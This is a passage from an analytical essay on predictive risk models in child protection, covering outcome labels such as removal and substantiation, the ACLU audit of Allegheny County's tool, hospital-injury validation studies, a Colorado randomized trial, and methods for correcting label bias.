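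Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, describe a separate Allegheny model for Hello Baby, a voluntary programme that supports parents of newborns. The model predicts removal by a child's third birthday. They preferred removal mainly because it also requires the courts, whereas reports come from the community and substantiation comes from the agency.

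Court review is an advantage of using removal as a label, because a judge can refuse a removal that the agency has not justified, which prevents some mistaken 1s in the label column. But it does not correct mistaken 0s, because judges don't review families whom the agency never brings to court.

Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024) also chose to predict removals. In *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, they used 195,639 Danish referrals and reached an AUC above 0.87. Removals could be this predictable because caseworkers identify danger consistently or because they follow consistent habits.

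### The ACLU's audit

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) led an audit of version 2, using data and model weights that the county supplied. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* questions whether anyone can measure the accuracy of a tool that influences the agency actions it predicts. This is the feedback problem described earlier.

In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services points out that investigators never see the score, so it cannot sway their view of the family. But the score can still affect whether the family is investigated.

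The auditors also tested how much the model's performance depended on its more contentious predictors. Retraining it without juvenile probation records lowered its AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737. Leaving out every variable that permanently marks people who have ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits made the same tiny difference. Yet 27% of Black households in the data had someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households. The ACLU concludes that including such records is a policy choice that developers have presented as a technical one.

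The small gain in accuracy is in predicting removals. If caseworkers and courts treat a juvenile record as a reason to remove a child, the variable would improve that prediction whether or not it has anything to do with harm. Even a small gain could be worth having if it helped identify children in danger, but a gain in predicting removals may not do that.

A third criticism concerns how the county presents the scores. It uses the highest score in the household, so it would treat a call about a five-year-old who scores 5 as high risk if a sibling scored 18. Under that rule, 33% of Black households in the audit would have been high risk, compared with 20% of other households. The developers had mostly reported accuracy for individual children. When the auditors tested the tool in ways closer to how staff use it, the AUC was sometimes lower and false alarms more common.

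The audit shows that apparently minor design decisions affect who gets a high score. But it does not compare the scores with injuries or any other independent sign of harm, so it cannot show that the families with high scores were safe.

### Do high scores go with injuries?

The developers' best reply to the objection about removal is that their scores also predict events that no caseworker controls. For version 1, they had a third party link 64,371 reported children to the records of Pittsburgh's main children's hospital, where about a quarter of the children had at least one visit. They then took each child's highest removal score and counted visits for different injuries.

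Physical assaults had led to hospital visits for 3.14% of children who scored 20 and 0.18% of those who scored 1, a 17-fold difference. Self-inflicted injuries were about 21 times as common among children who scored 20, but accidental falls were only 1.4 times as common (5.25% versus 3.79%). If high scores only identified families who were poor or went to this hospital often, one would expect falls to rise much more steeply with the score.

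But these comparisons exaggerate how well the tool predicts injuries. Some of the hospital visits took place as early as 2002, eight years before the first reports, so an assault might have led to a call and raised the score, rather than the score predicting the assault. Using each child's highest score also gives children with many reports more chances to score high, and the comparison leaves out children with scores between the two extremes.

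For version 2, the developers repeated the analysis in four ways, two of which counted only injuries that followed the scored report. They also compared children who met the county's high-risk rule, which covers about a quarter of reports, with the rest. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Hospital visit after the report | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
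| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

An odds ratio of 1.73 is a moderate difference. If 10% of the other children later had an injury, about 16% of the high-risk children would.

The developers included cancer as a check. Maltreatment doesn't cause childhood cancer, so a link between cancer and the score would suggest that the score was picking up something else, such as how often a family used this hospital. They found no strong link across all children, and the estimate is compatible with no link (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.61). But for children who were not Black, the cancer ratio of 1.68 was statistically significant and slightly higher than their ratio for abusive injuries. Cancer is rare and this result may be due to chance, but it makes the check less reassuring.

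The scores were also less closely related to injuries among Black children. If agencies removed some Black children who were in less danger, a high predicted chance of removal would be a weaker sign of harm. Differences in who goes to hospital, or in how doctors record injuries, could also produce this pattern.

Odds ratios within each group cannot show whether the tool treats the groups equally. Suppose that 2% of low-scoring children and 4% of high-scoring children in one group are later injured, compared with 4% and 8% in another. The odds ratio is about 2 in both groups, but a high-scoring child in the first has the same risk of injury as a low-scoring child in the second. Readers could detect such a gap only if the developers published the actual injury rates at each score for each group.

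### A substantiation model passes the same test

A model trained on substantiation can also identify children at higher risk of death and hospital admission, so the hospital results do not show that removal is a better label. Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, in *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, trained a model on substantiated findings for New Zealand children born in 2010 and used it to score those born in 2011. Children in the top 10% of scores were 4.8 times as likely as the others to die between one month and one year of age, and twice as likely to go into hospital.

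Allegheny's Hello Baby model, trained on removals, gave a similar result. Children in its top 5% were 4.5 times as likely as the others to die at that age (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 7.7). The comparison is rough because the countries and cutoffs differ, but it suggests that a model trained on either label can identify families whose children face more danger of many kinds, perhaps because both labels are related to addiction, violence and poverty. A label that is useful for this purpose can still be unfair to particular groups or places.

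### What injury records leave out

Doctors' records are biased too. The studies of fractures and head injuries described earlier found that doctors looked harder for abuse in Black children and missed more of it in white children. If that persists, a code for "abusive injury" may contain the same racial error as a substantiated finding, and a model that predicts both could seem to pass an independent test because the two share that error. The error would be largest for injuries whose cause is disputed. The diagnosis of a broken arm is much less open to interpretation, but the break may have been accidental.

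Most serious injuries to young children seem to be accidents, or at least doctors record them that way. In *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012) examined 260,294 English hospital admissions of children under five with a fracture or an injury to the head or neck. Only 3.2% had a code related to maltreatment. The true share is probably higher, since Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that such codes greatly undercount maltreatment. But a model trained on all injuries would still learn a good deal about which children have accidents.

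Injury records also miss much maltreatment. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants* found that 70% of the children it studied had no documented injury before doctors diagnosed maltreatment. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, so its claims cover many of the families agencies investigate. But *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* found that models based only on these claims identified abuse and neglect with low to moderate accuracy. Maya's missed meals and her night alone would probably not appear in a hospital database.

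### A trial that counted hospital visits

Grimon and Mills used injuries to test whether a model that predicts removal within two years helped children, which is more useful than knowing whether its scores correlate with harm. They ran a randomized trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams deciding which reports to investigate could see the model's score, from 1 to 20, for about half the households, chosen at random. The model's designers had chosen to predict removal because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records, even though staff had some discretion over it.

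The researchers measured harm with an index of six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, emergency visits that better care might have prevented, and the rare visits with an explicit maltreatment code. The index used hospital data that the tool's designers did not have. Children with higher risk scores had more harm on this index. Harm was also 0.46 standard deviations higher among children who entered foster care during the trial. This supports treating removal as a sign of danger, although closer medical attention in foster care might account for some of the visits.

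When teams could see the score, children had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, and the harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The agency did not investigate more families overall. These results are much stronger evidence of a benefit than a correlation between scores and injuries. However, the index result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had specified the six types of visit in advance but not how to combine them.

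The trial doesn't show that the benefit came from predicting removal accurately. Teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved staff from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. If so, a model trained on substantiation might have helped as much. A trial could test this by giving some teams a removal score and others a substantiation score, but this one compared a removal score with no score.

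### Training on deaths and severe injuries

Deaths and critical injuries are too rare to train a model of this kind on, even though the aim is to prevent serious harm. Nobody doubts that these events matter, and the agency has less control over them than over removals. But an old statistical rule of thumb calls for about ten events per predictor, so Allegheny's 21 cases would support two predictors. The county's first removal model used 71, which would require 710 deaths and critical injuries, or about 166 years of cases at the same pace. Modern methods can manage with fewer cases than the rule suggests, but 21 would still not be enough.

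Developers can find more cases by combining several counties or by widening the definition. Combining counties brings back differences in how officials investigate deaths and decide on their causes. A wider definition includes events that may be unrelated to maltreatment. The Hello Baby researchers, for example, grouped deaths from violence, accidents and maltreatment with near-deaths, and found 1.77 cases per 1,000 births, or about 93 among 52,520 children, compared with roughly 950 removals.

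They used these events to check their removal model. Children it ranked in the top 5% for removal risk were 5.5 times as likely as the others to die or nearly die in one of these ways (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 9.0). Two simpler rules, choosing a similar number of families at random from those on Medicaid and choosing teenage mothers, identified children with only about three times the risk of the others. The model therefore seems to detect something beyond low income or a mother's age.

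Even so, a relative risk of 5.5 implies that only about 21 of the 93 events happened to children in the top 5%. More than 99% of the 2,626 children in that group did not die or nearly die. A model trained on these events might do better, but even if 80% of them fell in its top 5%, about 97% of the children in that group would not have died or nearly died.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged families. Offering extra help that parents can refuse does little harm, even if 97% of them did not need it to avoid a tragedy, and many would benefit in other ways. An investigation is harder to justify when false alarms are this common. New York City's model, which is wrong about most of the cases it flags, already has a milder version of this problem.

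A model trained to predict removal can miss the worst outcome, a child's death. The Hello Baby researchers left children who died before age three out of the training data, on the grounds that they were no longer at risk of removal.

Allegheny's developers trained the first version of their model on removals, then chose the score above which staff would have to investigate by looking at how many deaths and critical injuries fell above it. The threshold they chose captured 24% of all reports and 49% of the 123 reports involving a child who died or was critically injured. That is about twice what chance would produce, but most of these deaths and injuries happened before the report or at about the same time. The developers included them as a sign of which families were in serious trouble, and did not argue that an investigation could have prevented them.

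Only 18 of the reports had a score and came more than 50 days before the event. Half of them scored 15 or higher, compared with about 30% of all children. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a result that good about 6% of the time. For version 2, the developers again counted only deaths and near-deaths more than 50 days after the report. Each extra point on the scale was associated with 0.074 more deaths and near-deaths per 1,000 children (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.108). The link is probably real, but there are too few cases to show whether it holds equally for every group.

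### Advice to North Carolina's legislators

In 2026 North Carolina's legislature considered whether the state should build its own model. The death of a child, Dominique Moody, had prompted the debate. One version of a child welfare bill would have set up a pilot programme, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 280 (2025-2026)*. Carolina Journal's *NC budget funds key Dominique Moody reforms* reports that the state budget left the programme out. North Carolina still won one of the ten federal grants for predictive analytics.

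The FREOPP FAQ, on file with the legislature, advises checking a model against injuries and deaths it was not trained on. The Hello Baby researchers likewise consider rare events poor training targets but valuable for testing. FREOPP also recommends leaving out race and geography as predictors and testing how the model performs for different groups.

This is good advice, but the FAQ doesn't specify how strong the link with injuries should be, or what a state should do if it is weaker for some children than for others. Allegheny's version 2 could pass despite its weaker results for Black children, and so could New Zealand's substantiation model. A more demanding test would be to train several models on the same families, each with a different label, and compare the injury and death rates among the children each one ranked highest. Allegheny's developers made one such comparison, between re-referral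 and removal scores. A state that also included substantiation could see whether switching labels had helped.

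## Correcting the label or limiting its use

An agency that keeps substantiation as its outcome label can still try to reduce the harm from errors in that label. Statisticians have proposed ways to correct for these errors using existing records. Other researchers suggest collecting better records or not using the scores in decisions about individual families. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other fields or from models that predict other outcomes.

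### Leaving out predictors that track detection

The simplest correction is to change the predictors and keep the label. More information normally improves a prediction, but *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* gives a condition under which adding a predictor makes it worse. The analyst should drop a predictor if, among people who are alike on everything else in the model, it is associated with a higher chance of the recorded event but a lower chance of the real one, or the reverse.

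This happens in the two invented counties from earlier, where maltreatment is equally common but caseworkers in County A substantiate more readily. Findings are correct 72% of the time in County A and 90% in County B, so of two families with an earlier finding, the one in County B is more likely to have maltreated a child. Suppose half of the families that have maltreated a child do so again within two years, and 5% of the others maltreat a child in that time. The real risk is then 37% for the County A family and 45% for the County B family, but their chances of a new finding are 11% and 7%. A model that includes the county therefore ranks them in the wrong order. Without the county, the model scores both at about 10%.

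The researchers tested the idea on a synthetic copy of health records that contained both the proxy and a good measure of the real target. They trained two models to predict patients' medical costs, a common stand-in for medical need. One used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. Whatever the size of the care programme, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients, whose costs tend to be lower than those of equally sick white patients.

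Their other test is closer to child protection. It used 25,918 felony cases, but they had to simulate who really reoffended. Whether leaving out the neighbourhood helped depended on how they assumed it was related to crime. A child-welfare analyst can likewise measure how a predictor relates to findings but has to assume how it relates to maltreatment. In New Zealand, the local office would meet the condition for leaving a predictor out if it mainly reflected how readily staff substantiate, but probably not if it reflected heavy drinking that the other records missed. The researchers also prove that extra predictors help when the errors in a label are pure noise.

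The condition doesn't justify dropping a family's earlier findings as a predictor. They may exaggerate the risk in families the agency already watches, but those families probably do maltreat children more often than others, so earlier findings are probably associated with higher rates of both recorded and actual maltreatment. Leaving out a predictor also doesn't correct the label of a maltreated child wrongly recorded as 0.

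### Trusting cases on which workers agree

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) change the label in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. Allegheny County's model predicts removal, a label that misses children who were in danger but whose families could manage with help at home. Hotline workers may recognise many of these cases. The researchers therefore use the workers' decision as the label when nearly all of them would decide the same way, and the recorded outcome otherwise.

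Agreement among workers is hard to observe because only one worker handles each call, so the researchers train a model to predict the workers' decisions. They infer agreement if the model is at least 95% sure of the decision and stays sure when they give any one worker's past decisions more weight. Without the second check, a single worker who took most of the night calls could make it look as if the workers agreed.

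In real hotline data, workers treated some calls as high risk when a model predicting removal from the home did not. The combined label significantly improved precision (the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly) for these calls.

The method assumes that when staff agree, they are correct, which the data cannot confirm. The researchers tested this assumption by simulating 20 staff who decided which emergency patients needed priority. A model trained only on hospital admissions had an AUC of 0.795 for predicting the patients' true need. When all the staff wrongly turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, a model trained on the combined label still had an AUC of 0.807, because the staff's decisions were not uniform enough to count as agreement. When they turned away every woman, the model learned to do the same and its AUC fell to 0.602.

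This approach would help a model of substantiation less. Removal and screening are separate decisions, so one can fill gaps in the other, but a finding is already a caseworker's judgement. Replacing it with the finding most caseworkers would make would change few labels. An agency could instead train only on cases where agreement was nearly certain, but few positive findings would qualify. Even among California reports of drug or alcohol use during pregnancy, agencies substantiated neglect in only 62.9%. Caseworkers can also agree on the wrong answer, as the example of Maya's aunt showed.

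### Estimating the errors and reversing them

If an analyst knew how often maltreated children and other children receive a finding, undoing the errors would be simple arithmetic:

real risk = (score − mistaken rate) / (detection rate − mistaken rate)

The detection rate is the share of maltreated children with a finding, and the mistaken rate is the share of other children with one. In County A these rates are 28% and 1.2%, so a score of 3.9% corresponds to a real risk of (3.9 − 1.2) / (28 − 1.2), or about 10%.

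The labels alone cannot supply these two rates. Each row below would produce the same share of findings in County A.

| Children who are maltreated | Detection rate | Mistaken rate | Children with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1.45% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 28% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 15% | 1.1% | 3.9% |

More records would only measure the 3.9% more precisely. Dividing the children into groups doesn't solve the problem either, because ten groups give the analyst ten observed rates but twelve unknowns (each group's real risk and the two error rates). Still, if the error rates are the same for everyone, the mistaken rate can't be higher than the lowest group's rate of findings, and the detection rate can't be lower than the highest group's.

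Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, describe three kinds of outside knowledge, which they call anchors. Any two are enough to correct the label. One is a group known to be at no risk, whose findings must all be mistaken. Another is a group certain to have the real outcome, whose rate of findings equals the detection rate. The third is the true rate for the whole population. Mumpower and McClelland used a similar method to estimate that 26% of maltreated children had a finding. They took the overall rate from the federal incidence study and assumed that no finding was mistaken.

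A wrong anchor produces a wrong answer without any warning. Suppose County A's analyst believes that everyone in the riskiest group, which scores 14.6%, was maltreated, when only half were. She would use 14.6% as the detection rate, and the child who scored 3.9% would appear to have a real risk of 20% instead of 10%. Guerdan and colleagues ran into this problem after adding known errors to data from an Oregon health insurance lottery and a job-training experiment. In the Oregon data, the highest estimated risk was about 85%, and corrections that assumed someone was at 100% performed poorly in both datasets. Corrections that used the no-risk group and the overall rate worked well, but the researchers knew the true overall rate. A child protection agency doesn't know that rate, and it cannot verify an anchor when nobody observes the real outcome.

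Even the right correction would not change how the children are ranked, because the formula rescales every score in the same way. An analyst would need separate anchors for each county or racial group to remove label bias between them. Setting those anchors requires knowing how much maltreatment there is in each group, which the two sides of the racial bias debate disagree about.

The method's main advance is that it accounts for the effects of intervention. Error rates may differ between families under investigation and other families because those under investigation are watched more closely. Guerdan and colleagues found such a difference in data from a health programme. Among patients without high need, high costs wrongly indicated high need for 64% of those enrolled and 37% of those not enrolled. Their method allows separate error rates for the two groups and gives some past cases more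 weight, so that the people who received an intervention resemble the whole population.

In simulations with known error rates, this method was 73% to 75% accurate, compared with 47% to 56% for a model that ignored both the errors and the intervention. When the researchers had to estimate the error rates, accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%. The reweighting also assumes that the records contain everything important that influenced earlier decisions, but hotline workers hear a good deal that the database has no field for.

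### Reading the case notes again

Researchers could instead create a new label by reading each file's case notes with the finding hidden and applying one definition of maltreatment throughout. This would reduce the effect of differences in state law and standards of proof. It could also produce labels for families on alternative response, who have notes but no finding. Slep and Heyman's field test suggests that people can agree closely when they have explicit definitions.

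Reading thousands of files is expensive, so language models are an obvious candidate for the work. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gives recent figures on how well they agree with people, though on a different task. It examines language models that build risk models, with child welfare as one of three subjects, and checks an automated judge of their answers against an author's labels. On one measure in the child-welfare task, the judge and the author agreed on 82 of 90 answers from Anthropic's models (kappa 0.81) and 51 of 54 from OpenAI's (kappa 0.89). This is encouraging for coding text to a fixed scheme, but answers to a modelling problem are very different from a caseworker's notes on a family.

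Even strong agreement would not show that the labels are right, because the caseworkers who made the findings also wrote the notes. A caseworker who believes Maya's aunt will write that the children were not alone, and a careful reader will code the file as no neglect. A caseworker who has decided to substantiate has reason to record the evidence more fully. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) analyses notes from a Midwestern agency and warns against using them to predict maltreatment because of their biases.

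*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) used records of 277 families to test how well such notes could identify cases in which children did not return to their parents. A model using 19 topics extracted from the notes identified 35.7% of these cases. A model using parents' scores on a standard questionnaire identified 16.7%, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. The notes therefore contained some information that the questionnaire lacked, but not much. This is only weak evidence about recoding, because broad topics are much cruder than a definition of maltreatment and the models predicted reunification rather than maltreatment.

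Recoding a small sample of files may be more useful than recoding all of them. Suppose reviewers read 400 unsubstantiated files from each of two offices, without knowing which office each file came from, and judge that 30% from the first and 15% from the second describe maltreatment. If the two offices keep equally full notes, this shows that the first is leaving more real cases unsubstantiated, which the agency could not have learned from its labels alone.

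### Separate models for each type of maltreatment

Keddell argues that when a single label covers all maltreatment, factors that raise the risk of one type may cancel out those for another, leaving the model to rely on weaker signals such as contact with government agencies. Suppose 3% of infants have a finding of physical abuse and 1% a finding of emotional abuse, and the rates are reversed for teenagers. If no child has both, 4% of each group has a finding, so age appears irrelevant. Separate models for physical and emotional abuse would each give age a large weight.

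Separate models would also show which predictions depend most on local judgement. If a state narrowed its definition of neglect, the agency could focus on the neglect model and might not have to change the physical abuse model. But each model would have fewer positive cases to learn from. Physical and sexual abuse together made up 5,912 of New Zealand's 19,623 findings in 2014, or 30%. These rarer outcomes are hard to predict, as New York City's model shows.

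Caseworkers also choose which type of maltreatment to record, and a family with several problems may have a finding for only the easiest one to prove. If a model predicted each type separately, someone would still have to decide how a 10% risk of neglect compares with a 3% risk of physical abuse. People who use a single label make the same judgement about harm without noticing.

### Scoring places instead of families

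Some reviewers of New Zealand's model preferred using it to plan services. Keddell quotes Fluke's recommendation that the government direct preventive services to areas with more children at risk instead of referring individual families. Fluke worried that a family might receive an ineffective service and that its "failure" might then become grounds for removing the child. Another reviewer, Shlonsky, suggested putting more resources into disadvantaged areas.

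Averaging over an area removes much of the random error in individual findings, but differences in local practice remain. If an agency divided its budget between the two invented counties according to their findings, County A would get 69% of the money although it had only half of the maltreatment. The ranking of real areas can also depend on which record is used. In New Zealand in 2014, Wairoa had a larger share of children notified to the child-welfare agency than Clendon, but Clendon had a larger share with a finding (3.6% against 2.0%).

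In December 2025, Green, Glass and colleagues published a study plan, *Aligning a Household-Level Service Array Through a Jurisdiction-Wide Child Maltreatment Prevention Effort*, that proposes an area model of this kind. They would divide a jurisdiction into small squares and estimate the level of maltreatment in each using the addresses of past cases, for which their main example is substantiated findings. The predictors would include arrests for violent crime, local deprivation, and places such as bars and day-care centres. Families in the highest-scoring squares could then choose from services such as nurse visits and early education.

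The plan would test the model on squares not used to fit it, but the test would rely on the same kind of label. An area where people readily report maltreatment, or where the local office readily substantiates it, could therefore look like a genuine hot spot. The researchers would group squares by race and poverty so that a jurisdiction could guarantee each group a share of services. This might limit the effect of over-reporting, but the size of each share would be a policy choice rather than a measure of need.

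Green and colleagues argue that offering optional support reduces concerns about fairness. A mistaken high score does much less harm when it leads to an offer of support than when it leads to an investigation. But a mistaken low score can still deprive a neighbourhood of help it needs, and families there would have no way of knowing.

The plan's last stage, after perhaps five years, returns to scoring households. A new model would predict each household's risk of maltreatment under every possible combination of services and identify the combination with the lowest risk. A household that received services and had no child-welfare record would count as "maltreatment absent". Yet a nurse who visits every week may report neglect that would go unnoticed in a household without visits. Nurse visits could then seem to increase maltreatment, and the model might recommend withdrawing them. Guerdan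 and colleagues' separate error rates are meant for this kind of problem. In September 2025, the plan's team was still recruiting a jurisdiction to try it.

### Routine checks on the label

Whatever correction it chooses, an agency can document what its label means. For Maya's row, it might record that a 1 means any substantiated finding within two years of the report, that the state requires a preponderance of the evidence, and that screened-out calls and alternative responses count as 0 unless a finding follows. It should also list the dates of any changes in law or policy that affect findings. This would take little work. Outsiders could see what a score predicts, and later analysts would know to be careful about combining records from before and after a change.

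An agency should review its model when the law changes, but it can't properly refit the model right away. If a state raises its standard of proof on January 1, 2027, the first reports with two full years of outcomes under the new standard will be available in January 2029, and a full year of such reports will be available at the end of 2029. Until then, analysts could compare predicted and actual findings over a shorter period, such as six months, and tell staff if the model's predicted percentages have become too high. When the agency refits the model, it should also reconsider its thresholds, since lower scores may reflect the new law rather than safer children.

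Agencies should also compare predicted and actual findings in each office, using a version of the model that does not include office as a predictor. A model that includes it will tend to match each office's rate automatically. Suppose the model predicts findings for 20% of children in an office and staff make findings for 35%. With only 100 children, chance alone could easily move the rate by 8 percentage points in either direction, but a gap of 15 points deserves attention. It could reflect local practice or needs missing from the records. The agency could ask outside reviewers to read a sample of that office's files alongside files from an office where the two rates match.

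### The case for using a flawed score, and the case against scoring at all

A score trained on a poor label might still be better than no score. Keddell, who is critical of these models, acknowledges that in some studies professional judgement predicted future risk no better than chance. Statistical models have often outperformed experts in studies comparing the two. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers making these comparisons typically assume that the experts were trying to predict the recorded outcome. A model trained on findings has an advantage when predictions are judged against findings.

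Grimon and Mills's trial avoided this problem by counting hospital visits. Children had fewer injuries when staff could see a score, and the researchers conclude that algorithms can improve decisions even when workers don't follow them mechanically. This is a good reason not to insist on a perfect label. But the tool predicted removal rather than substantiation, and a clear summary of each family's history might have helped as much without any score.

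Others think that better labels would not make it right to score families. Moon and colleagues argue for moving away from predictive algorithms in child welfare and using case notes to study how the system works. Their own models predicted poorly, but the data covered a few hundred families and included no linked government records, so this result doesn't show that all such models will fail. Saxena and colleagues object more broadly that a score at one moment can't give a complete picture, because families' circumstances change during a case and the system itself can add to their difficulties by watching them closely and giving parents little say.

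Keddell adds that practitioners tend to treat statistics as solid knowledge. A high score could then lead to more intrusion than a family's situation warrants, and a low one could lead staff to overlook a child who is being abused. Even a parent who accepted that a score was accurate might object to being ranked using records that the government collected for another purpose, and correcting the label would not answer that objection.

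Removing the score would still leave past findings in the file, however, and a caseworker might give them more weight than a model would. Agencies need some way to choose which reports to investigate, but they don't have to rank families nobody has reported, so the objection to scoring is stronger for those families.

According to Keddell, New Zealand officials set aside the plan to score every baby because they lacked "sufficient certainty" that the benefits outweighed the risks. They recommended waiting until there were enough services for the children the model would identify. But in 2016, tests of the model as an aid for handling new reports were still under way.
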